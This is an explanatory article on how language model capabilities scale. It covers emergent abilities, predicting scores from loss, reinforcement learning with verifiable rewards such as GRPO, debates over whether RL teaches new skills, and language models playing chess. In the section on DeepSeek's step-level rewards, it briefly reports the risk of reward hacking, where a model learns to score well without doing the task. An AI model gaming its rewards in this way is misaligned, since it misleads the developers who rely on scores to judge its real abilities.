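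Some thresholds do not depend on how a task is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a reasoning task, the retrieval problem, that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers, because each layer can do only a limited part of the work. This proves that real thresholds can exist, but not that they caused the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. Those changes concern how a small model writes, which is quite different from a large model learning to do arithmetic.

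Others doubt that there are many separate abilities to explain. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a study by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities combine in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. On this view, a large model passes many new tests at once mainly because it has become better at using the examples in its prompt. But this doesn't explain why in-context learning improved.

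In October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Both sides accept that scores on strict metrics can rise steeply while loss usually falls smoothly. Their practical disagreement is about whether someone with only the smaller models can predict when the rise will come.

### From loss to test scores

One way to predict a model's test scores is to look at its loss instead of its size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores regardless of size, so a small model trained on enough text could match a larger one.

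On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered school and professional exams and mathematical word problems in both languages, every model performed at chance until its loss reached about 2.2, and scores then climbed gradually. A developer whose models all had a loss above 2.2 would therefore have seen no sign of progress on those four tests. In one experiment, all 28 of the smaller models, each trained on no more than 500 billion tokens, were still above that loss.

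Du and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the bend. On the two sets of exam questions, they measured the probability the model gave to the right option, which can change smoothly, and the bend was still there. The Brier score improved earlier, but they warn that a better Brier score does not always mean a model has got better at the task.

A model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at identifying the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence gets an average score of 1.5, where lower is better, while a model that gives every option a 25% probability gets 0.75. Part of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA may have been of this kind.

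The threshold of 2.2 applies only to models that share Du and colleagues' training text, tokens and network design. They found it using models that had already crossed it, so it is more useful for explaining when past improvements appeared than for predicting the next one.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tried to predict scores in advance. They trained 104 models on three collections of web text, some of them with far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's rule recommends. Their method has two steps. A scaling law first predicts the loss of a planned model. A second formula then turns that loss, L, into the share of test questions the model will get wrong:

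error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

If ε and k are both 1 and γ is 10, the formula reduces to the ten-step calculation, in which the chance of success is e^(−10L). Gadre and colleagues instead estimated all three constants by fitting the formula to smaller models, since a real collection of tests mixes short and long answers.

In the first step, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using 300 times less compute than the full training run. In the second, they predicted the error rates of a 6.9-billion-parameter model using 20 times less compute than it took to train. The table shows the gap between the predicted and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rate.

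| Training text | Average of 17 tests | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (science facts) | HellaSwag (what happens next) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The average result across tests was easy to predict, unlike the results on individual tests, because prediction errors in different directions partly cancel out. If a model's true error rate on HellaSwag were 30%, a prediction that was off by 82% of that rate would miss by about 25 percentage points. A developer could rely on the predicted average when choosing between two sets of training data, but not on the prediction for any one skill.

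Even the average was hard to predict without a fairly large model in the fit. When the team left out their largest, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the prediction error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They had also chosen the 17 tests because small models already did clearly better than chance on them, which excluded tests like MMLU, where their models were still near chance. The main result therefore shows that researchers can predict how an existing ability will improve, but it is much weaker evidence that they can predict when a missing one will appear.

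In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied scaling without training new models. They collected the scores of about 100 public models on standard tests and found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences between models. Within a model family, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed an S-shaped curve that they could predict from weaker models. The predictions work best when some of those weaker models have begun to improve, because the flat part at the bottom of the curve contains little information about where the rise begins.

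Researchers in 2026 questioned whether predicting a test score requires predicting the loss first. Bu and colleagues cite a paper in which Krajewski and colleagues fit a power law directly to the logarithm of accuracy, for models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues found that this extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. Bu and colleagues extended their own law, which covers a whole training run, from loss to test scores, including HellaSwag accuracy.

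*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest scores that models usually reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checks the estimates against later models. These limits stayed mostly stable, except in mathematical reasoning, where newer models kept exceeding them. FrontierMath scores also rose quickly. Developers have used reinforcement learning heavily in mathematics, and a formula based only on pretraining compute doesn't account for that later training.

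### Abilities that work only most of the time

Models with high scores can also be unreliable on easy questions. Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) from questions that people find simple. They started with questions that at least one model had answered wrongly and wrote 544 new ones. The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of the same question, the average fell to 86%.

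Given that drop, many of the mistakes must depend on chance or on small changes in wording. If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions, repeating them would leave its score at 97%, but five tries would lower it to 86% if the failures were completely random. So a user who has seen a model answer a question correctly cannot be sure that it will do so again.

The models' main weakness was perception. Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance, so they don't show how badly it can do.

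Small failure rates matter more in long tasks. If each step has a 97% chance of success, a task of 20 independent steps succeeds 54% of the time. Real systems can do better if they notice and correct their mistakes, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still had difficulty recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

The difficulty of a task for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on some of the hardest mathematics problems available, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks carried out through a computer's command line. These scores cannot be compared directly, since each test has its own level of difficulty, but they show that one score would be little help in predicting the other.

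*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers one explanation for why models fail at simple, repetitive tasks. In a process called attention, a transformer gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it affects the output. When the input contains many similar tokens, such as the digits of a very long sum, small errors in these weights can make the model use the wrong one. A formula based on this idea matched the error rates of Google's Gemini models and DeepSeek's R1 on several tasks, including some in which the prompt spelled out the correct procedure.

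## Has reinforcement learning brought the two approaches together?

Developers now train language models by trial and error after pretraining, using methods that descend from game research. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relied on people to judge which answers were better. Van Duijn and colleagues call the newer method an improvement because it does not need those judgements. However, it needs tasks with a checkable outcome, such as mathematics problems.

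### How the training works

Suppose the problem is to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 7. One training step goes like this:

1. The model writes eight answers, each with its working. It draws every token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program reads the final number in each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 142 and 0 if it isn't.
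3. The training program compares each answer's reward with the average for the eight.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average answers become more probable and those in below-average answers less probable.

After its parameters are adjusted, the model attempts other problems. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek developed the best-known way of doing the comparison, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give its formula for scoring an answer with reward r:

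score = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The scores depend on how hard the problem is for the model at that moment:

| Right answers out of eight | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
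|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on the parameters. Problems that the model always solves or never solves don't change them, because every answer's reward equals the average.

Eight answers provide little evidence, so GRPO also limits how much one training step can change the model. For each token, it divides the new probability by the old one and stops rewarding increases once this ratio passes a limit. If the limit is 1.2 and a token in a right answer had a probability of 0.20, raising that probability above 0.24 in the same step earns no further reward.

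Every token in an answer gets the same score. If the model makes a mistake, notices it and recovers, training reinforces the mistake along with the recovery, and only averaging over many answers separates the two. Karpathy complained about this in his interview with Patel, comparing the method to sucking supervision through a straw. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, the model could write up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and a solution of up to 2,048 tokens. A right-or-wrong verdict provides at most one bit of information about all those tokens, whereas pretraining provides a target at every token.

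DeepSeek tried to get more information from each answer by scoring its intermediate steps. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it gave this up because it could not easily define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one was correct. Using a neural network to score the steps also risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task. To avoid the same problem, DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of a neural network to reward final answers.

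### What carried over from AlphaZero

| | AlphaZero | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | A pretrained language model |
| Source of problems | Positions from its own games | Mostly a collection that people or other programs prepared |
| Judge | The rules of the game | A program that checks answers or runs tests |
| Opponent | A copy of itself | Usually none |
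| What training imitates | The moves that tree search preferred | The model's own better answers |
| Extra thinking when in use | Tree search | A longer written chain of reasoning |

Both methods learn from attempts that the system generates itself and that can be scored exactly. Khatri and colleagues used some of their chips to write answers and others to adjust the parameters, much as AlphaZero had separate chips for playing games and for learning from them.

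In other respects, language models are more like the original AlphaGo, which also imitated people before it began reinforcement learning, though language models have a far wider range of human behaviour to imitate.

Starting with imitation avoids the lack of rewards that made OpenAI's Universe fail. A pretrained model may solve a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, and at that rate about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one right answer that training can reinforce.

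A self-play opponent improves along with the learner, but a fixed set of mathematics problems becomes too easy as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they permanently dropped any problem that the model was solving at least 90% of the time. Their training set had about 53,000 problems. A developer who runs out has to find harder ones or have a model write them.

Most language models also train without tree search. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek tried it, following the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. A chess player can choose from a few dozen moves, but a model can continue a text in vastly more ways. Limiting the choices at each point could trap the search among poor solutions, and the team had trouble training a network to judge unfinished answers. Without a search like AlphaZero's to improve on its attempts, a language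 model has to produce a good answer by itself before training can reinforce it.

### Evidence that it mattered

OpenAI announced o1, its first model built around this kind of training, in September 2024. OpenAI's charts showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering. Until then, much of OpenAI's progress had come from pretraining, which it scaled up a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

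OpenAI kept its method secret, but DeepSeek published one in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from an ordinary base model using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, without worked solutions to imitate. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for the released model, R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected examples.

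The clearest comparison comes from loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, set OpenAI's losses beside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

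| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well, with losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

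The comparison is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI may have changed other parts of the later training, and o3 also writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord separates the effects of training and longer reasoning in Claude models. With outputs of equal length, 3.7 Sonnet did only somewhat better than 3.6 Sonnet, and most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning contributed to that advantage too, because it taught the model to make good use of the extra length.

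The timing of progress also fits. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and reasoning models such as o1 arrived at roughly that time. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes, that the acceleration was mostly at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, while others credit AI coding tools for Anthropic's acceleration.

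Epoch AI cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that its measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check. Progress on skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

Pretraining also continued to matter. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that, apart from GPT-4.5, its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text. If the acceleration is real, reinforcement learning alone can't explain the gains of 2026.

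### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a scaling law for reinforcement learning. They measured the share of problems a model solves, which cannot keep rising forever as a loss can keep falling. An S-shaped curve fitted their results better than a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the training compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 2:

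| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One third | 33% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 10 | 59.7% |

Tripling the compute from C_mid adds 12 percentage points, and more than tripling it again adds under three.

The team's longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The team tested the model on 1,000 problems held back from its training collection, so the result shows that they could predict progress on familiar kinds of problem. Progress on other kinds is harder to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained on mathematics and extended their curves to almost twice the compute. The curves predicted performance well in mathematics but much less reliably in programming and planning.

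Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute must increase about 10,000 times to match the gain from using 100 times more compute for answering. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more answering compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for training was about half as steep, and because the compute scale is logarithmic, the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases.

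Later models fit this rate. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes a further tenfold increase in training compute for o3. By Ord's rule, that should help as much as using about three times the compute to answer, and o1 did need about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score.

Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because laboratories started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. In November 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to this point, and expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further scaling required much more total compute.

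Ord also estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less certain because it depends on how much answering compute a given increase in training compute can replace, a rate that comes partly from Jones's work on Hex. Jones found that ten times more training was equivalent to about 15 times more search. At that rate, the required increase would be closer to 50,000 times than a million, though no laboratory could afford that either.

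The main reply to Ord is that the exchange rate depends on the reinforcement learning method. Khatri and colleagues found that different methods had different ceilings. In one case, computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. No amount of compute would have taken the less precise version to 55%, so expressing the improvement as a multiple of compute makes little sense. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones.

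Using a larger model also helped. Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) ranks increasing model size as the most effective of the four ways of using more compute that Khatri and colleagues tried. Pretraining a better model therefore also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, which Ord's comparison of separate budgets leaves out.

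This reply is limited because the easy gains may run out. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined all their best choices, undoing any one of them hardly moved the ceiling. They also didn't measure how training compute trades off against the compute used for answering, which is what Ord estimated. But later events suggest that methods matter a great deal. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is at most about ten times what Ord gives for the pretraining of models in 2024, far below the multiples in his estimate. The figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

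### New skill, or better use of an old one?

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned new ways to reason, or it may have become more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Raschka takes roughly the second view, that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training gives access to it.

Researchers test whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with one attempt, and Pass@1024 is the share it solves at least once in 1,024. A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost certainly solve it within 1,024 attempts. If reinforcement learning taught new skills, the trained model should still solve more problems than the base model when both get 1,024 attempts.

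In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each, but often fewer when given many. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 50% chance of solving one problem on each attempt and a 1% chance of solving another. Its Pass@1, the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 25.5%, and its Pass@1024, the same average for 1,024 attempts, is practically 100%. If training raises the first chance to 90% and lowers the second to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45%, but Pass@1024 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

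There were two main replies. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and found that it could solve a wider range of problems than before. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to counting only final answers, because a model given a thousand attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They found that checking the reasoning as well can change which model scores higher.

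Cheng and colleagues found both patterns when they trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result matched Yue's, with a higher Pass@1 and a lower Pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding some programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

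They also compared the strategies in Qwen's written solutions to 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used binary search, a faster method, in 11 of its 16 answers.

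Those strategies weren't necessarily new. If a base model uses a strategy 1% of the time, 16 attempts will miss it 85% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that reinforcement learning can produce all of these results just by changing how often a model uses each strategy. In their simplified model, training keeps the strategies that worked on the training problems and leaves their relative odds unchanged. If training keeps two strategies that the base model used 5% and 15% of the time on some new question, and only the first one works there, the chance of using a working strategy rises from 5% to 5 / (5 + 15), or 25%. If neither works, the chance falls to zero, even if the base model used to use a third strategy that did. New strategies therefore aren't needed to explain the results, but the simplified model can't rule them out because it assumes a fixed list of strategies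 from the start.

The test is odd, though, because an untrained Go network gives every legal move some probability and so could in principle play a perfect game by luck. Nobody concludes from this that AlphaZero's training only drew out a skill that was already there. The important question is whether the base model could have produced the result in practice. If a base model has a 50% chance of getting each step of a 50-step proof right, it will complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises the chance per step to 90%, it will succeed about once in 200. Training has only made good steps more likely, but the model can now produce a proof that it could not have produced in practice before.

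How much reinforcement learning on one kind of task improves others depends on the model. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics always improved mathematics, but on many unrelated tasks the same training helped either Qwen or Gemma and hurt the other. Adding programming problems improved programming but not every other task. Reinforcement learning has thus brought back some of the narrowness of the game systems. Developers still have to create problems and ways to check the answers for each kind of task they want to improve, though they now start with a model that can already attempt nearly all of these tasks.

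### The case against starting from human text

Some of the people who built the game-playing approach think it is a mistake to combine the two by starting from human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton argue that the supply of high-quality human text is running out, and that a system that learns from it cannot get past what people already understand. A system trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and one trained three centuries ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To find out that a theory is wrong, they argue, a system has to make predictions, act on the world and see what happens.

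David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents that learn continuously over months or years, as an animal does. The rewards would come from measurements of the world instead of human opinions about an answer, because an expert who grades a plan in advance can reward only what they already think will work. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, for example, and a tutor from exam results. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which has raised $1.1 billion to pursue this approach.

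Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. He said it has no real goal, because predicting the next token changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal no action is right or wrong, so there is nothing for experience to correct. He also objected that such models stop learning once people start to use them. Patel replied that imitation could be a good starting point for learning from experience, and cited the models' success at the mathematical olympiad. Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is a kind of computation, while the facts of the physical world have to be learned by interacting with it.

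Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, makes a different criticism. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models are trained on. He wants systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next in abstract terms, without every detail, and use those predictions to plan. He has also argued that a model that generates one token at a time is bound to drift away from correct answers, because the small risk of error at each token compounds.

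LeCun does not advocate more reinforcement learning. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning to predict unlabelled data is the bulk, learning from labelled examples is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. DeepSeek's recipe fits those proportions fairly well, with 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but LeCun objects to using text for the pretraining.

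Results from 2026 count heavily against some of these arguments. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was produced by agents running on a system first trained to predict human text. No person had completed that proof, so a system that starts from human knowledge is evidently not confined to it, even if the agents took their central idea from Buckmaster's unpublished work. LeCun's argument about drifting also fits badly with a long proof that a computer has checked line by line. The argument assumes that a model never notices its mistakes, but reinforcement learning rewards answers in which the model notices them.

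The same results support another part of Silver and Sutton's case. OpenAI credits its model's abilities partly to reinforcement learning, which gives the model a goal and lets it learn from the consequences of what it writes. Silver and Sutton said that learning from experience would take models past imitation, and in mathematics it has. They were less right about how much human data such a system could usefully start with.

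Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the physical world still applies. Proofs and programs can be checked in seconds at little cost, as the result of a Go game can, and the models have improved most in these areas. Finding out whether a medical treatment works may take years. LeCun can point to the best models' trouble with images in *Humanity's First Exam*. Ordinary reinforcement learning ends before a model's release, so it does not provide the lifelong learning that Sutton has in mind. Ilya Sutskever, who did as much as anyone to promote scaling, says that it is giving way to a new period of research.

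### Combining them on purpose

Demis Hassabis expects general AI to need both approaches, combining the world knowledge of models such as Gemini with the search and planning techniques of AlphaGo. He also expects it to need specialised tools. For instance, a general model could call on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

He calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and tree search, and writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Like the rules of Go for AlphaZero, Lean determines which steps are legal and when the proof is complete, so the search can work on unfinished proofs. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more.

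At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, it reached the standard of a silver medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. It kept training during that time by writing variations of the contest problem, learning from proving them, and working its way towards the original. Like self-play, this gave it a supply of problems near its own level, which a fixed set of exercises does not provide.

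A year later, an advanced version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard, writing its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Hassabis says its method also drew on AlphaGo. The general model did better than the specialised one, though the specialised work had helped researchers build it.

AlphaEvolve applies search to computer programs. Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The search improves the program without changing the language model's parameters. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so Hassabis compares this discovery to Move 37, the move against Lee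 Sedol that commentators first took for a mistake.

AlphaEvolve works only on problems for which someone can write an evaluator, and Hassabis does not think finding better solutions to such problems is the highest form of creativity. His test for a general system is whether it could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

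## How well do language models play games?

Games allow a direct comparison between general models and specialised systems, and most of the evidence comes from chess. The results depend heavily on whether the player is a general model whose only exposure to chess was in its training text, a transformer trained only on games, or a language model connected to a chess program or other tools.

### General models at chess

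The first surprising result came from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. Given the moves so far in a chess game, written in standard notation, it could usually continue sensibly. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) put its rating at 1755 against other programs on Lichess, a free chess site. It also solved 66.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles.

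Many later chat models were much worse. In *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, models such as GPT-4o mini played 30 games each against a program that picks legal moves at random, and none of them won. Most of their draws came from reaching the 200-move limit. The chess engine Stockfish beat the same opponent every time, in 32 moves on average. The prompt may explain part of why the chat models did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. They had to pick actions in a dialogue and could not see the earlier moves, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was continuing a game record, a kind of text common on the web.

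Models that reason before answering play better. In August 2025 Google launched Game Arena, where general models play one another without tools. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that the organisers estimated o3's strength at 1686 on a human scale, against 1395 for the runner-up, xAI's Grok 4. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess table, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* by Oran Kelly (2026) of Google DeepMind.

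The most recent ratings come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent benchmark whose newest entries date from November 2026. It gives each model the position and the moves so far. A model that attempts an illegal move gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game.

| Model and reasoning effort | Rating (95% range) | Games | Moves legal at first try | Cost per game |
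|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 (2038–2449) | 13 | 99.8% | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 (1973–2384) | 18 | 99.7% | $3.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 (1895–2096) | 61 | 99.5% | At least $1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 (1637–2098) | 11 | 98.2% | About $2.09 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 (1545–1741) | 118 | 99.6% | $0.04 |
| o3 | 1334 (1079–1589) | 27 | 99.2% | $1.63 |
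| GPT-5.5, high | 378 (258–498) | 38 | 97.2% | At least $1.06 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is equivalent to about 2130 on the International Chess Federation's scale, the level of a strong club player. Among the listed models that answer without reasoning first, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the best three years after its release. GPT-5.5 is a year newer than o3 but does no better than the random mover, whose rating the benchmark fixes at 400. Chess skill evidently doesn't rise in step with general ability, or else the benchmark's prompt suits some models badly.

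Ratings from different benchmarks can differ by hundreds of points. This benchmark gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rating of 1587 at high effort, while *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports 2071 after 32 games against different opponents. Both ratings use Lichess scales, but one scale is for slow games and the other for fast ones. The Gemini models rank near the top in both benchmarks.

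Kelly says that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" instead of brute-force calculation. That is true of a model that answers at once, but models that reason in writing first clearly get much of their playing strength from that reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash has a rating of 328 with minimal reasoning, 649 with a little and 1866 with a medium amount.

Illegal moves have become rare but still matter over a whole game. A model whose moves are legal 99.5% of the time has an 18% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a 40-move game. At 98.2%, the chance is 52%. On another benchmark, *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026) reports that the best model in July still forfeited up to 8.5% of its games through illegal moves and some weaker models forfeited about a third, whereas a beginner who knows the rules almost never forfeits this way.

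Models make far fewer illegal chess moves when they are given a list of legal ones. In *ChessArena* (2025), 8.7% of the replies from ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking contained illegal moves without a list and 0.3% with one. Some failures come from formatting rather than chess ability. In one mode, o3 made illegal moves only 1.6% of the time, but 51.1% of its answers were in a format the benchmark could not read.

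### Transformers trained on chess alone

A transformer can play much better chess than this if it learns only chess. In a study first published as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take 8,864 days to compute one at a time.

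A transformer with 270 million parameters was trained to predict the chess engine Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. The program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the best, so it can't make an illegal one. Memorising positions would not have been enough, since almost every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. The program solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with a search of 400 simulations per move.

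The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the gap. People resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on and sometimes avoid defeat. Programs may also exploit the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The two ratings may not be comparable either, because people and programs on Lichess mostly play within their own group.

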